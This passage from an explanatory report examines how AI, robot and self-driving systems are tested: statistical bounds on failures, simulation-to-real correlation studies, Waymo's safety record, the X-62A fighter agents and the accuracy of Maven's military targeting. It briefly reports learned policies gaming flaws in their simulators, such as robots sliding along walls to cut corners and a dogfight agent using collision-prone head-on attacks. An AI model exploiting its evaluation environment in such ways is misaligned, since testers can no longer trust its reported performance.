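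Real systems face many more than three conditions. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, far more than anyone can test. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that characterising an AI system's performance across an operating region takes large amounts of test data, while military test programmes have small samples and may miss critical scenarios. The Department of Defense also warns that models are sensitive to small changes in input, so the assumption of a stable rate within each condition may not hold. Testers have to pick the few conditions that matter most, so they need a view about what causes the system to fail.

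### When a result can be transported

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out what such a view must contain. They call a result "transportable" if researchers can work out a causal effect in a new population from an experiment in another one, plus observations of the new one. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect for each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is:

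P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The star marks quantities for New York. The formula expresses the earlier weighted average, with the effects from the trial and the ages from New York's population. For the recogniser, x is using it to search, y is finding the person, and z is the weather.

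Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which doesn't affect the outcome but varies with age. Suppose the two cities differ in proficiency. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, it needs adjusting. When nobody has recorded age, the data can look identical in both cases, so statistical analysis can't show whether to adjust. Testers would make this kind of mistake if they sorted the recogniser's flights by month. Month stands in for snow, so reweighting by month might work elsewhere in Scotland but would fail in New Zealand, where January is in summer.

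Their third example concerns a variable that the treatment itself changes. A rescue team that trusts the recogniser may start launching the drone in weather that used to keep it on the ground. Weights based on last year's callouts would then be wrong, because the team needs weights that reflect the weather in which crews fly once they have the recogniser. It can learn these only from early use.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two places. They assume that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a criterion for deciding from any such diagram whether a result can be transported. The answer can be wrong if the diagram is wrong. Doctors often know why age matters to a treatment, but engineers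 may not know whether a neural network depends on the colour of the grass. If the engineers mark every mechanism as possibly different, they can learn nothing about the new place from the experiment.

### Failures that nobody has seen

An average success rate is of little use for judging the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Testers often see no such failures, so they need to know how much they can conclude from a test without one.

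If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. If the recogniser completes 300 searches without a failure (another invented result), the bound is about 1 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but a system with a rate above 1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. One failure in the 300 searches would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

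The approximation is too high for small n, where the exact formula is better. For the Tesla that passed all ten situations at Mcity, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. If volunteers used the same ten hiding places for all 300 searches, and the result depended only on the place, the testers would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26 per cent. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2 per cent of the searches take place in snow, that is about six of the 300, and six searches without a failure can't rule out a failure rate in snow as high as 39 per cent.

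*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

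That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with 95 per cent confidence. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well.

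Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, close to the 275 million in RAND's first calculation. That distance alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars are as safe as human drivers, because RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At the 2013 rate, average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and drivers twice as safe would have caused one or two. Chance can easily produce one, two or three deaths in either case, so comparing deaths would still give only weak evidence.

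The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers after 7.1 million miles. RAND had calculated that detecting a 20 per cent improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles, but a larger difference takes far fewer miles to detect. Waymo now puts the reduction in injury crashes at 82 per cent.

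An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows why the mix of conditions still matters. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin their rate was higher than the human one. A city with few miles barely affects the average, and even by March 2026, Austin accounted for only 15.8 million of Waymo's 220.6 million miles, or 7 per cent. With so few miles, the Austin result could also be partly due to chance.

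### Correcting real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones, but their results may be wrong. Seif and colleagues want testers to combine evidence from tests with different levels of realism, which is hard in the armed forces because separate organisations run the tests with different aims. A statistical method called control variates can combine real and simulated trials to estimate an average, such as the average search time, even if the simulator is biased.

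Suppose crews carry out 100 real searches with the recogniser, averaging 31 minutes (all the figures in this example are invented). The testers replay the same 100 searches in a simulator, which gives an average of 26 minutes. They then simulate 10,000 more searches with the same mix of weather and terrain, and these average 28 minutes. The simulator is too fast, but it also indicates that the 100 real searches happened to be about 2 minutes easier than usual. The testers correct for this:

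corrected average = real average − β × (simulated average of the paired searches − simulated average of the extra searches)

The coefficient β converts simulated minutes into real ones, and the testers estimate it from the pairs. If β is 1, the corrected average is 31 − (26 − 28), or 33 minutes. The simulator's constant error of 5 minutes cancels out when the testers subtract one simulated average from the other.

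The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired trials. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate shrinks to 1 − ρ² times its original size, so n real trials give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials without simulation. At ρ = 0.9, 100 real trials are equivalent to about 526. At ρ = 0.4, they are equivalent to only about 119, which may not be enough to justify building the simulator. With 1,000 extra simulations instead of an unlimited number, the equivalent at ρ = 0.9 falls from 526 to 379.

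In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the method on self-driving cars at the chip company NVIDIA. They took 138 real drives through intersections, rebuilt each one in a simulator and added 781 simulated drives. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to estimate equally precisely how close the car came to other vehicles. The correlation of 0.995 is exceptionally high, probably because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives.

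By contrast, Luo and colleagues measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials and found a correlation with simulation of just 0.07. Using the simulations reduced the variance of the performance estimate by 0.3 per cent. They then used 50 of the pairs of real and simulated results to train a program that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, and its variance fell by only 6 per cent overall.

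Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a related method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. With 60 paired trials, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 per cent when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, by just over 20 per cent at 0.59 and not at all at −0.05. The control-variate formula gives a reduction of about half at 0.72. Much of the difference probably comes from their more cautious intervals, which are valid even for small samples. They warn that ordinary control-variate intervals can miss the true average too often, because testers estimate the variance from the same few trials. When they checked this by using one simulator as the "real" world for another, the problem tended to get worse as they added simulations.

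Pairing is often the hardest part, since testers must reproduce each real trial in the simulator. In robot learning, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) describes doing this one step at a time, by resetting the simulator to a state that the real robot was in and repeating the robot's action. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need pairs. It trains a program to predict real results from simulations, older software versions and data from other places, then uses real trials to correct the predictions. This cut the variance by up to 38.4 per cent, so at best 100 real trials gave as precise an estimate as about 162 would have given alone. The real trials must still come from the conditions in which the system will work, so a system that will work in snow must still be tested in snow.

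None of this helps much with rare failures either. If all 100 real trials succeed, the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to use. *Sim2Val* states that its method covers average performance and leaves out the rare, severe cases that matter most for safety.

### Agreement in level and in order

Organisations often use a test to choose between systems. For that purpose the test doesn't have to predict the success rate in the field, as long as it puts the systems in the right order. Five invented recognisers show the difference:

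| System | Success in simulator | Success in field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% |
| B | 97% | 74% |
| C | 88% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 52% |
| E | 80% | 42% |

Simulator scores are on average 22 points higher than field scores, but they separate the good systems from the bad ones. Researchers use three measures to describe how well simulator and field results agree.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores fit a straight line when plotted against each other. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and here it is 0.80. Subtracting 20 points from every simulator score wouldn't change it, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulator predicts the right level of performance.

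The most common form of rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The simulator swaps A with B and D with E, which gives 0.8 again. Each swap lowers the correlation by the same amount, and would do so even if A and B differed by only a tenth of a point in the field.

Mean maximum rank violation, a measure from robotics, accounts for the size of ranking mistakes. For each system, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in field performance. They then average these differences across all systems. A and B each get 8 points, D and E each get 10, and C gets 0, so the average is 7.2 points. An average of zero would mean that the order was perfect. A buyer who trusted the simulator would choose B, which performs 8 points worse in the field than A.

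With only five systems, these measures are very uncertain. A 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r is usually calculated by converting r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normally distributed with standard error 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.8 and n = 5, the converted value is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.71. Converting the ends of the interval back gives a range from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the simulator's results could track field results almost perfectly or have a weak negative correlation with them. With 20 systems, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.55 to 0.92. The rank correlation is no more conclusive, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings of five systems score 0.8 or higher, so a random ordering would do so one time in fifteen.

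A correlation also depends on which systems the researchers include. Among the three best recognisers, A, B and C, it is only 0.02. Nearly all of the agreement comes from their lead over D and E, which a buyer may already have known about. Studies that measure how well simulators rank real robots should therefore report how many systems they compared and how different those systems were.

Correlation across systems also differs from the ρ in control variates, which compares single trials of one system. A simulator can rank robots well without predicting which attempts will fail. Badithela and colleagues note that simulators often agree well with reality on averages over many tasks, but that predicting the result from one starting position is extremely hard. Uncertainty in ρ also matters, and some researchers allow for it. The procedure in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce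 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates an interval for the correlation during robot training and switches off the simulated correction if the interval includes zero.

### Stating a result with its conditions

Makers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. These typically include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. A safety result applies only to the part of the domain where the vehicle has been driven. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so their crash rates can't be applied to country lanes in winter.

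In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that, in addition to the domain, a comparison needs a defined outcome, a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and a suitable comparator. The crash reports that American regulators collect lack mileage, so a company that drives more can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. California's reports of how often self-driving systems were disengaged during testing include mileage, but companies choose their own routes, so one that tests on easy roads can look better. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that states these assumptions before anyone compares systems. They also point out that the operator usually has the best data on exposure and an interest in the result.

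A useful statement about the recogniser would give the software version, the users, the place, the outcome and the results for each condition. It might read: "In daytime searches of Scottish moorland, version 3.2 led duty crews to the volunteer within an hour in 855 of 900 searches in clear weather, 48 of 80 in haze and 6 of 20 in snow. There were no searches at night, in freezing fog or over forest." A rescue team in Norway could combine those rates with its own weather records. It would see that the snow figure comes from only 20 searches, and would know to run its own trials before using the recogniser at night. If the developers retrained the model, the team would need new figures.

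## Do results from simulation carry over to robots, cars and aircraft?

The Norwegian team could try night searches in a simulator before sending anyone up a mountain, but this would help only if simulated results carry over to real searches. Researchers check this with paired trials, in which the same system attempts matched tasks in a simulator and on physical equipment. They call the difference in performance the simulation-to-real gap. Most published paired trials involve robots, which can fail at a task hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Few involve cars, and hardly any involve fighter aircraft.

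### Robots that slid along walls

In an early experiment of this kind, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (*Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2020) put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room and scanned it to make a virtual copy. Nine navigation programs then steered a small wheeled robot between the same points in both rooms, 405 times in each. The simulator, Habitat, had much the same settings as in a 2019 research competition. The correlation between the programs' simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely.

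A simplification in the simulator's physics caused much of the mismatch. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, and could cut corners that way. The programs had learned by trial and error in simulation, and some had learned to exploit this. The real robot stopped whenever it touched anything. With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844.

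That figure is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise, chose the one that agreed best with the real runs, and reported its agreement with those same runs. A fairer check would have used new programs or another room. With only nine programs, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97.

Sliding seems to have harmed the simulator's accuracy as a test more than the programs trained with it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reaching the goal by a short route, the three programs trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The competition's organisers could therefore have ranked the entrants wrongly even if every entrant had built a good robot.

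### Three simulators for robot arms

Most later work concerns robot arms on tables. A "policy" controls the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran about 1,500 paired trials on two kinds of robot, using a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They adjusted the simulated motors until the arm reproduced recorded movements, and put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects. On one robot's tasks, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92.

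Li and colleagues also tested whether a result from the simulator, where one policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm and another much less so, would hold on the real robot. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the first policy's performance again dropped more. However, the simulator made larger ranking errors when they matched the background and a drawer to reality but left the arm unmatched than when they did no visual matching at all.

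Simulators that work for one generation of policies may not work for the next. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested SIMPLER and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, with five recent vision-language-action (VLA) policies. The nine tasks included picking up, turning, opening and closing objects. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the objects, their layout or the wording of the instruction. For each combination of policy, task and change, they planned 20 simulated trials and five real ones, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials.

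The table shows how well each simulator ranked the policies, averaged over the types of change, and how much each type of change reduced their performance. For each policy, the researchers set the least harmful change at 0 and the most harmful at 1, then averaged across policies.

| | Average rank correlation with reality | Harm from new appearance | Harm from new wording | Harm from new layout | Harm from new objects |
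|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | – | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

SIMPLER did worst, despite good results two years earlier. This may be because its photographic backgrounds don't work for a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, and most recent policies use such a camera.

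The study's main finding is that a good simulator makes policies fail in the same ways they fail in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts. REALM was the only simulator that reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts did the most harm and new objects did fairly little, so a developer who relied on it would probably work on the wrong weakness. VLA-Arena still ranked all five policies perfectly when the wording changed. A simulator can apparently rank policies correctly for the wrong reasons, and there is then little reason to expect its ranking to hold for a policy outside the test.

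The finding is plausible, but it rests on only three simulators, and the rankings are uncertain. With five policies, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Each real score comes from about 45 trials, so a policy with a true success rate of 50 per cent could easily score from 35 to 65 per cent. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise in the real trials. A policy called π0.5 ranked first in both REALM and VLA-Arena for all four types of change, and it was the best policy in the real trials for three of them. A buyer who always chose π0.5 without any simulation would have done just as well.

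### Letting the policies practise

A policy trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator only because the images look odd, and such a failure doesn't help predict how it will handle a real cup. To address this, the June 2026 study fine-tuned each policy, giving it a little extra training on demonstrations from the simulator. Ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20, however, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The researchers found the best number of demonstrations by comparing the results with the same real trials, so 0.875 is probably too high, for the same reason as Kadian's 0.844.

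In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues gave robot policies practice in simulation without using the test scenes. Their system, PolaRiS, turns a video of a few minutes into a three-dimensional scene that a simulated robot can work in, with less than 20 minutes of human effort. They fine-tuned five policies on about 350 demonstrations from 15 simulated scenes, then tested them in six others. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.83, across 600 real trials and more than 93,000 simulated ones. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much fine-tuning again weakened it.

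The same policies were also run on LIBERO, an older simulated test. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although some did well on the real robot and others badly. A test that almost every system passes can't separate good systems from bad ones, and Habitat had the same problem in 2019.

Jain and colleagues also compared PolaRiS with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials at many laboratories, and got a correlation of 0.98. Only four policies had scores in both, however, so the 95% interval extends down to about 0.3. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that uses a neural network instead of a physics program. The network generates video of what the robot would see after each movement, and the simulator's ranking of eight policies closely matched RoboArena's. Jain and colleagues had found an earlier model of this type unreliable, because its video showed events that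 would not really happen when the robot touched things.

### Where the policy was trained

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement between simulated and real results among the newer systems for building scenes from video. The correlation averaged 0.911 over seven tasks and five policies, without any practice in the simulator. However, three of the tasks included only three policies, and three unrelated points give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. The paper also reports that SimFoundry beat PolaRiS by 0.59, but PolaRiS ran without the fine-tuning that its developers consider necessary.

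SimFoundry's success rates were often far from the real ones even when the ranking was right. In a task of stacking a bowl and a cup on a plate, one policy that had learned from real demonstrations succeeded in every real trial but in only 34 per cent of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) reports a smaller error in the same direction, with simulated success usually 7 to 14 percentage points below real success.

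When a policy is trained in the simulator, its simulated results can instead overestimate its real performance. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a policy entirely on simulated demonstrations of throwing a cup into a bin. It succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated trials and none of the real ones. When they added simulated variants of the objects to its training, its real success rate rose to between 9 and 45 per cent, depending on how many variants they added. Its simulated success rate stayed at 97 or 98 per cent.

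Their results for putting a marker in a drawer allow a direct comparison between two versions of π0.5:

| Version of π0.5 | Success in simulator | Success on real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated demonstrations | 60% | 20% |
| Trained on real demonstrations | 20% | 60% |

A buyer who relied on the simulator would choose the version that fails four times out of five on a real robot. SimFoundry's high correlations, by contrast, come from policies that had not trained in its scenes. If one supplier has trained in the simulator and another hasn't, their simulated scores can't be compared. Light practice helps, perhaps because it gives every policy some experience of the simulator without letting any specialise in it.

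### The laboratory table

In all the studies of robot arms, "real" means a robot in a laboratory, usually at a table with a few objects and a researcher standing by. The June 2026 study used only one type of robot, and its authors warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking of simulators. None of these studies measured how well laboratory results carry over to a kitchen or warehouse where the objects are dirty and people get in the way.

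Two good correlations in a row don't guarantee a third. Suppose that, across a set of robots, the correlation between simulator and laboratory is a, and the correlation between laboratory and field is b. The correlation between simulator and field can then be as low as:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The simulator's correlation with the field is at least 0.62 if a and b are both 0.9, but it could be zero if both are 0.7. A developer who knows a but not b therefore knows very little about how well the simulator predicts performance in the field.

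### From simulated crossings to a test track

Researchers working on cars have mostly asked whether a simulator can find dangerous situations. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The obstacle was a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform, whereas Mcity used virtual cars. A Lincoln running the free self-driving program Apollo turned right at a junction while the dummy started to cross, paused and then continued.

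They first simulated 1,294 versions of this crossing, varying when the dummy set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it waited. In about 2 per cent of the versions, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the dummy, which they counted as unsafe. They then ran two unsafe versions and five safe ones on the track, several times each.

| Result in simulator | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
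|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 31 to 86 per cent for the unsafe cases and 70 to 99 per cent for the safe ones. But the simulator clearly helped the team find unsafe runs. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. If crossings were as rarely unsafe on the track as in the simulator, 25 random ones would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of including an unsafe run.

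The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one version, the simulated car passed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one track run the distance was 1.94 metres. In another version, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because the crew had to start the dummy by hand. Apollo also behaved differently when Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations, so a single simulated run can't represent a whole test case.

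The researchers replayed the track data to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. Apollo hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. In four other runs, it kept switching between giving way and going ahead, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. These results come from one car making one turn, so the percentages may not apply to other manoeuvres or to newer software.

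### Waymo's predictions and its record

Waymo has published both simulated predictions and a long driving record. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the human drivers with a simulated version of Waymo's software. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had set off the crash, it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react, avoiding 82 per cent of the crashes and making another 10 per cent less severe. In most of the remaining crashes, another car hit it from behind.

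Waymo's driving record shows 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, but the match with the simulated figure is a coincidence. The simulated figure is the share of past fatal crashes that the software would have avoided, while the road figure compares rates of all injury crashes, including any that only a robotaxi would cause, such as by stopping in a strange place and getting hit. A simulation based on human crashes can't include those.

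The human baselines differ as well. Every human driver in the reconstructions had crashed, so almost any replacement would have done better. Some had been speeding or had run a red light, and software that obeys the rules avoids such crashes almost automatically. In 2022, Waymo used a stricter baseline, a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes in that study and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent, so most of the benefit in those cases would have come from paying attention.

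Waymo's staff compare its driving record with a human crash rate, which they calculate from police reports in the areas where the cars operate. They add an allowance for injuries not reported to the police and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. These choices are reasonable, but each one changes the result, and the company made them itself. The insurance institute's study is useful because it came from outside Waymo, and it also found far fewer crashes.

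The simulations were right that Waymo's cars would crash much less often than human drivers. They did not predict a crash rate, so we can't tell from the record how accurate they were. Waymo could test its simulator by publishing a predicted crash rate for a new city before starting service there, and comparing it with the actual rate a year later.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

In August 2020, DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in the simulator. But the program received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor can provide. It also relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. Pilots' training rules forbid these because the aircraft may collide, but a simulated collision had no consequences for the program.

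In December 2022, AI agents began to fly the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over. DARPA reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. By September 2023, after 21 flights, engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents also had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. That month, the X-62A flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA did not say who won, but the safety pilots didn't have to intervene during the dogfights.

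Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the AI-controlled aircraft in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that Kendall trusted the safety arrangements, but one demonstration adds little evidence about how often the agents fail.

In 2026 the agents no longer had the perfect information they had in 2020. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they flew the X-62A using data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft, and made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the school ran this programme, HAVE HEAT,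 alongside a second one called HAVE HOLIDAYS.

Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. If intercepts on the same flight tended to succeed or fail together, the tests count as only eight independent trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 31 per cent.

There is only one X-62A, but the Air Force and DARPA have been converting ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight, with a human supervising. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that piloted flights of the modified jets had also begun. With several similar aircraft, testers could fly the same agent through the same manoeuvre many times and compare the results with the simulator's.

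The flights show that an agent developed largely in simulation can control a real fighter after much correction. Judging how well the simulator predicted the agent's performance would require success rates from both simulation and flight for the same agents and manoeuvres. The Air Force may have these figures, but it has not made them public.

### Which predictions held

Simulation has worked best for comparing systems. It has usually shown which of two robot arms was better when the difference between them was large, neither had trained in the simulator, and the simulated scene closely copied the real one. It has also helped find dangerous situations for a real car. It has predicted success rates poorly. In SimFoundry alone, simulated success rates were up to 66 percentage points too low for policies that had learned from real demonstrations and up to 97 points too high for those that had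 learned in simulation.

To check a simulator before relying on it, developers need to run several systems of differing quality in both simulation and the real world, compare the causes of failure as well as the scores, and set aside some of the real results while they adjust the simulator. Kadian and colleagues skipped the last step, as did the June 2026 comparison when it chose the amount of practice. Setting results aside takes little effort when a real trial lasts six minutes, as it did for Kadian's robot, but is expensive when each trial needs a fighter aircraft and its crew.

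## Do results hold when places, sensors and opponents change?

Results from physical equipment can mislead too, if the place, the sensor or the opponent changes after the trial. The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

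The 90 per cent in the headline was the confidence score the program gave its answers while it was getting most of them wrong, though writers often quote it as the program's accuracy before the switch. Recognition programs usually attach such a score to each label. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 per cent are correct, but here only about 25 were. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data. Operators often use the score to decide which labels to check, so a unit that reviewed only the low-scoring ones could have missed most of the errors.

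Simpson's 25 per cent figure came from a test, not combat, although Air Force Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions". The test usefully exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the program, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Testing both versions of each factor in every combination would take eight sets of trials.

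Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, blames this kind of failure on training data with too many images from one viewpoint. Carmakers can fix it by photographing more pedestrians from more angles. Armed forces can't easily do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles, so developers increasingly generate artificial images. Someone then has to check how realistic those images are.

### What the Maven figures measure

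The most quoted accuracy figures for military software in service are Pentagon data on Maven, its object recognition software, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. In these data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions.

The later accounts disagree about what the bad conditions were. Air Force Times mentions bad weather and poor visibility, while The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) links the figure to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Neither gives the number of images or the types of object, so a planner couldn't use the figures to forecast accuracy in another region. They also omit the analysts' accuracy in bad conditions. If it fell almost as far as the software's,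 the main problem was poor images rather than weak software.

Figures from Maven's first trials also seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the software's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be true if they measured different things. For example, if a video shows 100 objects and the software marks 80 of them but also mistakenly marks 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, but about 56 per cent of its marks are wrong.

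The clearest evidence on changes of place also comes from Manson's book. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of it, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

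Developers can sometimes repair such failures quickly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the team gathered more satellite images early in the war in Ukraine and had companies retrain the software overnight. By May 2022, American staff were frequently using it to pass possible targets to Ukraine. But retraining requires suitable images, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled ones. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre, which would leave someone with 1,000 to check in an area ten kilometres square.

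Changing the sensor also caused problems. The Maven team took software that had searched satellite images and adapted it to run on drones. It sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but Manson says that automatic target recognition on these drones has not yet succeeded. Recognition isn't the only problem, because the software is also difficult to fit to many types of drone.

More recent official accounts give speeds instead of accuracy. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. Whitworth was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was responsible for the models. The agency had also accredited two AI models, one for Maven, and could train new models in the field in hours or days instead of months. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does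 It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes dramatic improvement since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but also gives no accuracy figure. The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably out of date, but there is no newer public one, even though the United States has since used Maven in its war with Iran.

### The Epic sepsis model

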